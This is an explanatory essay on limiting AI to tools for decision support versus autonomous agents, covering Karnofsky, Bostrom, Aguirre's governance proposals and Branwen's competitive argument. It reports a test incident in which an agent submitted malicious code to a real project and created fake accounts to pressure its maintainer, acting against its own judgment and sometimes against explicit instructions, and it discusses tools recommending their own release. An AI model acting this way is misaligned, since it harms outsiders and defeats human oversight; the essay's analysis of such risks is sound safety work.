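# Tool AI versus autonomous agents: limiting AI to decision support and policy simulation

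## What separates a tool from an agent

Tool AI computes, predicts or proposes, and leaves every consequential decision and action to a person. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps, without anyone approving each one. Some researchers and campaigners propose that advanced AI should remain a tool. Their critics doubt that this limit would make AI safe, or that it would last once agents prove more useful.

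The dispute depends on where a tool ends and an agent begins, and people use both terms loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found no widely accepted definition of an agent. It quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and keeps control of how it does the task. Engineers also use "tool" in a sense unrelated to tool AI, to mean any function that an agent can call, such as a web search or a calculator.

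Much of the case for tools concerns decision support, which means supplying analysis, forecasts and options to someone who then decides. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives two pairs of examples that show where decision support ends. One financial program can only recommend trades, while another executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. One medical system suggests diagnoses for a physician to review, while another administers the treatment through connected devices. Policy simulation is a form of decision support for governments that uses a computer to estimate how each of several policies would affect people or an economy. A finance ministry might use a program to estimate household incomes, employment and tax receipts under three ways of raising the same revenue, and ministers would then choose one.

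### Karnofsky's definition

LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), accused the institute of assuming that any very capable AI would have to be an agent.

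In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool reports A, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would also give high values of P. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can replace the instruction to execute A with an instruction to display the results.

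Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky conceded that any behaviour, including that of Google Maps, can be described with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that the system acts to raise. But no such number drives the program, so nothing leads it to trick the driver.

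A self-driving car also has to plan a route, but it then steers, brakes and changes lanes. Nobody can undo the effects on passengers and other road users, and the car cannot wait for a passenger to approve each turn of the wheel. The route calculation could be identical in the two cases, which differ only in what happens to the result.

A year before the critique, Karnofsky discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, in a conversation and emails they later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky imagined a two-line program that passes some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, then prints the prediction. Tallinn answered that it would take only a trivial "master" program to turn this into something dangerous. The master program would repeatedly query the predictor to find which message to send to the internet to reach some measurable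 target, then send that message. The predictor would be unchanged, but the two programs together would act as a powerful optimiser. Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

That reply is less convincing now, because developers routinely put a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that controls when the model runs and what happens to its output. Many scaffolds do just what Tallinn's master program did. So whether an AI system is a tool depends on the whole arrangement of model, code and people, not on the model alone. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that competition makes the step from tool to agent very hard to resist.

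The reporting step also matters more than the Google Maps example suggests. A driver can take in a route at a glance. Armstrong (2012) pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that a plan from a very capable system would more likely be a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send to politicians. Nobody can judge such a list directly, so the person choosing would depend on the tool's summary. Armstrong thought that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem.

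### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the lines differently in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI far more capable than people. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists four types:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next.
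- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.
- A tool, in a definition that a participant quotes in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* (2014), is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

Bostrom's tool therefore differs slightly from Karnofsky's, because Bostrom looks at what goes on inside the system and Karnofsky at what happens to its output. An oracle, for example, may be a plain calculating device or a goal-pursuing agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Both are tools if a tool is any system that leaves decisions and actions to people, but only the calculating device is one if a tool must have no goals. Karnofsky disliked comparing tools to oracles because the discussions Karnofsky had read pictured oracles as unfriendly agents locked in a box.

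Bostrom distinguishes the four as ways of keeping control, rather than ranking them by power. Each could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle that can answer any question could explain how to build a sovereign.

### Three things that vary separately

The word "agent" bundles together what a system can do in the world, whether it pursues goals, and how often a person must approve. All three come in degrees, and a system can be high on one and low on another. (Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, is a further matter; it enters the physicist Anthony Aguirre's definition of artificial general intelligence, which combines it with autonomy and intelligence.)

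Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate what a system can do in the world from 0 to 5, based on how strong its effects are and where they fall. A system that can only observe gets 0 in every setting. For other systems, the rating rises as the setting moves from a simulation, to a "mediated" setting in which people must interpret and act on the output, to the physical world. A system with substantial influence through people gets a 3, the same as a system with narrow powers over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the numbers rough guides, but the comparison matters for tool AI because removing a system's power to act does not remove its effects if people follow its advice.

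The pursuit of goals is the hardest of the three to define. One participant in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion said that even Google Maps has a goal of sorts, which is only to arrange the pixels on a screen so that they show the shortest route. A more useful sign is whether a system keeps working towards the same result when something blocks it, and breaks a large aim into smaller ones to get there. This is independent of whether people leave the system alone. Grace, for example, imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes readable science books without aiming at any particular outcome.

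*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much a system does without its user, whatever its abilities. For example, a program that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a program with many capabilities may consult its user at every step. The paper defines five levels of autonomy, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

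"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" compares the levels using the same model, software and computer, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, they plan the work, and the system suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. When the user is a collaborator, the system drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. If a paywall blocks an article, the user decides whether to skip it. When the user is a consultant, the system plans and carries out the work over a longer stretch, asking the user for direction as it goes. The user can pause the system and request changes but may not be able to take over.

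The table applies the three dimensions to four familiar kinds of system.

| System | What it can do in the world | Pursuit of a goal | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Show a route | Scores routes once per request | The driver chooses the route and drives |
| Chatbot with no access to other software | Write text that may sway a reader | Works towards a good answer within a conversation | The reader decides whether to act on it |
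| Research assistant that searches the web | Fetch pages and write a report | Splits a question into parts and changes course as it reads | Seldom during the search; the reader decides what to do with the report |
| Coding agent | Edit files, run commands, put software into operation | Plans, tests and corrects until the program works | Varies with the user's settings and habits |

The route planner and the chatbot are tools, and the coding agent is an agent. The research assistant is harder to classify because it takes many steps that nobody approves, as an agent does, but its output is a report. Karnofsky had allowed for something like it, saying that a tool might have a fixed, safe set of simple actions for gathering data, such as Google queries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, makes a similar distinction. It requires that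 an agent can change things on a computer, not merely read them, and it distinguishes chatbots with web search, which mainly retrieve and summarise, from browser agents that can make purchases or run in the background. By that test, a research assistant is a tool as long as it can only read, but it becomes an agent if it is given a login and the ability to submit forms, even if the model stays the same.

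Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the model. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Experts delegated more per instruction than novices, with about twelve actions following each instruction compared with about five. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, so it understates how much coding agents do alone.

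### How language models are trained

The last three systems in the table run on language models, which fit Karnofsky's scheme less neatly than a route planner does. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program feeds the network a passage, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token, so it is about 0.7 when p = 1/2 and about 4.6 when p = 1/100. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, including a question that needs an answer. Pre-training scores the model only on how well it matches existing writing.

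Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model now writes whole answers or takes whole series of actions, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. The reward may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training strengthens behaviour that leads to high rewards. If a task takes fifty steps and the reward depends on the outcome, training favours planning, detecting failures and trying other approaches. Much of the goal pursuit in today's agents comes from this stage.

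Karnofsky had in mind software that lists options with a score beside each. A language model produces text and has no such list for a programmer to inspect. Execution is still a separate step, as Karnofsky wanted, because the scaffold handles it. If the model writes a command to delete old records, the command is advice if the scaffold only displays it, but becomes an action if the scaffold passes it to the operating system.

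### Agents in late 2026

Agents are already ordinary commercial products. Staufer and colleagues counted 30 general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They left out agents for a single field, such as legal analysis, so the true number was higher. Of the 30, 24 had been released or gained major new powers to act within the previous two years. Staufer and colleagues also note that chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

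The tasks have grown longer too. In March 2024 a leading model could handle work that takes a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The article cites METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, as finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has since been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

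*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September, describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40. When instructions are incomplete, it settles routine points from context and can ask the user a question while it continues with other work. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions, but OpenAI writes that it "waits for your input on consequential decisions". The model resembles tool AI when it waits, but it determines which decisions are consequential, whereas Karnofsky's tool leaves every choice to a person because it can do nothing else. If the model misclassifies a consequential decision as routine, that decision never reaches the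 user.

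## The case for keeping AI a tool

Supporters of tool AI want developers or the law to settle in advance what a machine may decide. The most detailed proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Aguirre argues that governments should "close the Gates" to AI that acts on its own and matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly everything. Companies would build "powerful, trustworthy AI tools" instead.

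### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining the three parts of his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental work). Systems with only one of these are familiar. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but does one job. A small language model can discuss anything, but it is weak and only responds to prompts. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was superhuman only at that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would permit them with careful management. He would prohibit only systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

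The combination makes people so effective that it would also let machines replace them entirely. A system far beyond human level could pursue its own goals hundreds of times faster than anyone supervising it. Aguirre concludes that such a system would take power from its owners instead of giving it to them.

Aguirre's category of tools is wider than decision support. He would permit a self-driving car, for example, even though it is an agent, because it does one narrow job. He also accepts that tools can be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and full AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill, but it isn't inherently unsafe in the way a tiger is.

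Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because raising one very far tends to raise the others. A very capable and general model may be easy to turn into an agent, which was Jaan Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky in 2011. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning, or training oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for a predictor without goals, is a more developed attempt at this. Aguirre also favours building large systems from many parts, some of them ordinary software, so that people can follow what passes between the parts and no single part comes near AGI.

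### Control with a number attached

For Aguirre, a tool is a system under meaningful human control, which requires two things. People must be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does and must not hand over key decisions. Whatever the system does on its own must come with a guarantee that limits its actions. Such a guarantee consists of the probability of an outcome and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish expected failure rates and defend them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

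Arithmetic shows why he insists on a number. If an agent oversteps its limits once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one breach in n independent tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% after 100 tasks and 63% after 10,000. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day would need a much lower rate, and would struggle to establish it by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a breach.

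Aguirre hopes to rely on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI that writes proofs to extend the method to scaffolds and perhaps to models themselves, though he calls the plan very ambitious. Another difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. Programmers can write one for an operator's ability to cut the power, but not for the requirement that a system make no key decisions, because which decisions are key depends on the circumstances.

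### How Aguirre would enforce the limit

Aguirre's four-part scheme in the chapter *How to not build AGI* relies first on computing power. The only known way to build powerful general AI is to run enormous computations, which need specialised chips that are much harder to copy than software. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

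1. **Accounting.** A standards body would define how to count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training and running a model. Developers would report any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. The second figure corresponds to roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would take about four months to reach the first. Developers would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate to each output.
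2. **Caps.** No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ per second, a hundred times the reporting thresholds. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model that large. The chips themselves could help with enforcement, because each can hold a secret key for signing messages. A chip could refuse to connect to others outside an approved list, or stop working until a regulator renewed its licence. Regulators could even check its location by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.
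3. **Liability.** Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them negligent. It would also be joint, covering every company responsible for the system, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it has strong enough guarantees. Courts could also order a dangerous project to stop.
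4. **Licensing.** A regulator would sort systems into tiers by capability. Developers in the lowest tier would only have to notify it, while those in the highest would have to prove numerical guarantees before they began to build. Some narrow and passive tools would still rank high, such as an AI with expert knowledge of viruses.

Aguirre puts liability before licensing because courts can apply it sooner. The European Union's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Liability also favours tools over agents more than the other parts of his proposal do. The caps would restrict an oracle and an agent of the same size equally, but under the liability rules a company could reduce its legal risk by removing a model's ability to act.

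The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable models, the cap would have to fall just as fast, because after five years a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 10²⁵ operations (2.5⁵ is close to 100). The United States and China would also each have to decide against building superintelligence for their own reasons before they could agree on checks, but competition pushes both of them to build it.

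### From an essay to a coalition

In January 2026 a group met in New Orleans to write a shorter and broader statement, which the Future of Life Institute published as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It calls for off-switches, a ban on AI that resists shutdown or improves itself autonomously, and a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. AFP reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that the signatories included the conservative Steve Bannon, the progressive group Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

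The preamble praises "controllable AI tools", but the principles do not require that all AI be a tool. They state that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and they call for review and independent oversight before highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control are developed. Someone who wants well-supervised agents could therefore sign. The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, so their number is better evidence of public unease about AI than of support for any particular rule.

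Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* followed in May 2026 and returned to tools. According to the announcement, reposted by Donline (2026), a blog that signed the Declaration, the series will offer a framework that ties responsibility to autonomy, so that controllable tools have a market advantage over agents. Assurance requirements would rise with capability and risk, and controls on computing power would remain. The series also broadens the criticism in *Keep the Future Human*, which was mainly about AGI and superintelligence. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre also criticised the races, already under way with much weaker systems, to capture people's attention, win their attachment and automate their work.

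Supporters give four main reasons for the limit: it would prevent a loss of control, keep someone accountable, protect self-government, and leave people free to build agents later. The reasons are separate, and some justify a weaker rule than others.

### Loss of control

People may be unable to correct or stop a system that pursues a goal in ways they did not intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends that in safety-critical work, organisations first limit which decisions AI can take part in, then ensure that a person can oversee the rest. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control, even without superintelligence. Feng and colleagues note that developers have nevertheless kept working on automation, probably in part because the usual benchmarks measure how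 well an agent completes tasks alone.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded an agent doing the kind of thing these writers fear. AISI had set several models a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

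AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, a combination the public cannot get. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions implied the exercise had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They stopped the agent just before it submitted the code, then added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let one copy continue and asked another what it thought of the attack. After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, the copy that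 continued went on attacking in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This gap between the model's answers and its actions is good evidence for tool AI, because a person who asked the model before deciding would have received the right advice. With fewer additions, however, the advice was often wrong too. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. The model's mistakes all favoured carrying on with the task. A tool that reasoned this way could mislead the person it advises.

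Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two models never did. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never did so, but they were also more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much the models had improved. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because it usually reasoned that the results it saw were fabricated. All the scenarios were hacking exercises, so they don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

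After the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it responded with tighter network controls and live monitoring. These measures restrict an agent without turning it into a tool, so the incident does not prove that people should give up agents.

### Accountability and self-government

An AI system cannot lose a licence or go to prison as a person can. Aguirre argues that since AI systems cannot bear responsibility, the law must place it on people and organisations. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies this to medical sign-off, court judgments and the release of safety-critical engineering. Where the rules require a person to be answerable, AI can contribute analysis but a human must give the final approval. The paper adds that responsibility must match real control, so a signature is worth little if the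 signer cannot understand or refuse what the system proposes.

Outside such cases, accountability is a weaker argument for tools. A legislature could make companies liable for whatever their agents do and still let them use agents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a recent German ruling that held a company liable for new statements generated by its AI, in a case about Google's search summaries. Because that system only produces text, the case also shows that a tool can cause harm without it being obvious who is at fault until a court decides.

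The argument from self-government would apply even to an agent that always obeyed. Aguirre points out that a government or company with obedient superhuman AI would no longer need the cooperation of the officials, workers and soldiers who can now refuse or resign. The Declaration says that decisions about how AI transforms work and civic life should have democratic support, and that AI should not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. If AI only advises, elected representatives still have to make the decisions and answer for them.

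But tools can concentrate power too. A small group could use excellent AI forecasts and persuasive AI-written text to dominate everyone else without delegating any decisions to AI. Aguirre accepts this, and calls for publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. He is wary of releasing powerful models for anyone to download because users can remove the safeguards. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools at all is "a clear...maybe".

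### What people would give up

Aguirre claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". His best evidence is that many of the most impressive systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size would be enough for 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth. But Webb's view is one economist's judgement, and AlphaFold shows only that some great benefits do not need agents.

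He concedes one real loss, that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases," but replies that cures would be of little use if AI brought about war or social collapse.

How much longer research would take with tool AI than with agents depends on how much of the work is analysis. Suppose that analysis takes up 80% of a medical research project, and that experiments, approvals and trials take the other 20%. A tool that made the analysis a hundred times faster would cut the project to 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of its former length, making it almost five times as fast. Even instant analysis would make it only five times as fast. An agent that ran laboratory equipment day and night might also shorten the experiments, but it couldn't shorten the years doctors need to see whether a treatment's effects last.

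Aguirre's broad definition of a tool also helps the claim, because it includes self-driving cars and other capable agents that do one job. A strict rule that a person must approve every consequential action would rule these out and slow down programmers who rely on coding agents. Restricting AI to narrow tasks also has limits. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably.

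Tool AI may be better for wages than autonomous agents. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automating more parts of each job raises both productivity and pay, until machines can do so much that pay collapses. Stopping before that point would keep most of the gain for workers, although Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs.

### The option of building agents later

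Aguirre responds to any remaining loss by arguing that people can build more powerful systems later. If they wait until they can do so safely, he argues, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, p₁ the probability if they wait, V the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and C the value lost by delaying. Waiting is better if (p₀ − p₁)V > C. When V is the value of the whole human future, even a small reduction in risk justifies a long delay, but waiting has to reduce the risk. If nobody uses the time to make agents safer, or if less careful developers use it to catch up, p₁ could be as high as p₀. The phrase "almost everyone" also understates the loss to people who die of curable diseases in the meantime.

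Many supporters of tool AI seem to favor it as a temporary measure. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published a scenario for 2035 in which controllable systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and Korinek, and nearly all of them preferred such a future "at least for the near term". A reader replied that only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban. The forum account that announced the scenario answered that the experts had also mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution, and might have reacted differently if asked to make it permanent.

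## The case that agents will displace tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tool AI would be unstable from the start. He reasons that keeping a person in the loop is slow and expensive, so those who remove the person will outcompete those who don't. He also argues that agents learn better than tools and would end up more intelligent. Branwen wrote most of the essay before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. General-purpose agents were not yet on sale then, but they are now, so his argument can be tested against evidence.

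### What approval costs

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that also explains the earlier example of medical research. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, a better machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person causes half the delay at one firm, better programs can at most double the firm's speed, while a competitor that has removed the person can keep getting faster.

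Office work is slower, but human approval can take up most of the time there too. Suppose a task takes an agent 200 steps and 40 minutes of computing, and a person spends two minutes checking each step. The checks take 400 minutes, so the whole job takes 440. A model ten times as fast would cut the total only to 404 minutes, whereas dropping the checks would cut it to 40.

The gap in cost also widens as computing gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. The checks in the example cost $400 at $60 an hour. If the computing costs $20 today, a fourfold yearly fall would bring it to $1.25 in two years, while the checks would still cost $400.

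Approval can still pay for itself if mistakes are expensive. Let q be the chance that a step contains a serious error, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and H the harm it would do. A check is worth making if qcH is greater than its cost, which is $2 here. With one serious error per 1,000 steps and a reviewer who catches half of them, H must exceed $4,000. Many office mistakes cost less than that, but a wrong drug dose or a deleted customer database can cost far more. Checking only selected steps would be much cheaper, if someone can tell in advance which ones matter.

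Branwen also expects reviewers to become less useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters chose among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people now mostly prepare the program's openings. But chess games have clear results, so it is easy to see when the human partner makes the team weaker. A hospital or ministry rarely gets such a clear comparison, so it may keep a useless reviewer or dismiss a valuable one.

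Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that long use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, but they conclude the opposite, that developers should give overseers' needs as much attention as agents' capabilities.

Customers add to the pressure to build agents because they usually want a result rather than advice. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. Branwen also cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher called it the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and credited its ability to account for each recommendation's later effects.

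*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise describes the human-in-the-loop arrangement as unstable, because it is rational for companies that want to expand to release unverified work. Measured output is then high, while people get less and less real value from it. On this account, agents could displace supervised tools even where their work is worse, as long as hidden failures don't hurt the companies using them.

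### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen's argument from intelligence would apply even if human time were free. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer. It should therefore do at least as well as the tool, and better where actions help. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses. The first condition is hard to meet. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider when it should have left the project alone, so its extra options made it more dangerous but no more useful.

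Learning involves choices at many levels, and Branwen argues that a system that learns to make them well will outperform one with fixed settings. The table gives examples of each kind of choice, with an assessment of whether a strict tool limit would rule it out.

| Where the choice arises | Example | Would a tool limit forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one calculation | A translation model looks again at the most relevant words, or computes for longer on a hard sentence | No |
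| During training | A program picks which examples to learn from and how large each adjustment should be | No |
| In collecting data | An image classifier searches the web for the pictures that would teach it most | Only if the search has consequences of its own |
| In designing the network | One neural network chooses the layers of another | Not if a person decides whether to use the design |
| In an environment | AlphaGo plays against itself; a robot practises gripping objects | Not in a simulation, but often in the physical world |

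The gains from choosing data can be large. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled A if it lies below an unknown cutoff and B if it lies above. A program that receives labels for random numbers needs roughly 1,000 labels to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. A program that chooses which numbers to have labelled can start with 0.5, learn which half contains the cutoff, and keep halving the interval, so it needs only ten labels, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a permitted error of ε, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). This is a toy problem, and the reduction is usually smaller on real data.

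Sometimes a fixed data set lacks what the system needs to learn. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program trained on it could not learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that never occur in human games. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games can also respond badly to some very poor strategies, because the human players in the data would not have tried them. A tool trained only on records of expert decisions could be unreliable in unusual cases for the same reason.

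However, Branwen defines a tool more narrowly than Karnofsky did, as a system that learns only from fixed data. Karnofsky's tool can be trained in any way, provided it leaves decisions to people. Language models use attention, the mechanism in the first row of the table, but that doesn't make them agents. AlphaGo could learn from games against itself and then only suggest moves to a human player. Most of the choices in the table are therefore compatible with tool AI. A strict limit would mainly rule out unsupervised trial and error in the real world, such as laboratory experiments that no one has approved.

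Branwen makes a better objection using Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Branwen assumes that Google constantly tests versions of the program on its users to see which get the most use. Drivers follow the routes, their journeys change the traffic, and the new traffic data goes back into the program. Branwen calls Maps a "secret agent" because this process selects for whatever increases use, even though each driver sees only a suggested route. A company can thus make a tool more like an agent without giving it control of a car.

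### How a loop turns a tool into an agent

A tool might also recommend its own release. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal using its controllers' money, energy and influence. The tool itself may be their most valuable resource, so the best plan will often be to let it act. The plan might not make this explicit, and could involve copying the software into another system or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

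The argument requires only a search that ranks plans by their results and counts the AI among the available resources. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. One reader objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not turn itself into an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that telling it to "suggest a plan and stop" does not restrict what the plan contains, but conceded that this was a toy example and that finding out how far it generalises would take much more work. A planner could rank plans lower for giving up human control, but its designers would have to decide by how much.

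In the event, people began turning tools into agents without waiting for a tool to suggest it. A short program is enough:

1. Send the model the goal and a record of everything done so far, and ask for the next step.
2. Carry out that step.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Go back to the first instruction, unless the model reports that the task is finished.

The arrangement is still a tool if the scaffold waits for a person to approve each step, and deleting the instruction to wait makes it an agent. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines the "agentic loop" as a cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a glucose monitor that runs such a loop but leaves the final decision to a human caregiver, and recommends this design as the default when the stakes are high.

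Jaan Tallinn's master program of 2011 had to try out many messages on a predictor to find the best one. A programmer can instead ask a language model what to do next, but the quality of the answers matters a great deal. If each step succeeds with probability r and any failure ruins the task, then 200 steps succeed with probability r²⁰⁰, which is about 13% when r = 0.99 and 82% when r = 0.999. Better models raise r and can also repair their own mistakes, so one failure need not ruin the task. The same short loop, which asks the model for each next step, is therefore far more useful with a model from 2026 than with one from 2020.

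### Agents at work in 2026

Agents have advanced furthest in programming. Earlier in 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said Claude writes 80% of the company's code. But people still made most of the planning decisions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

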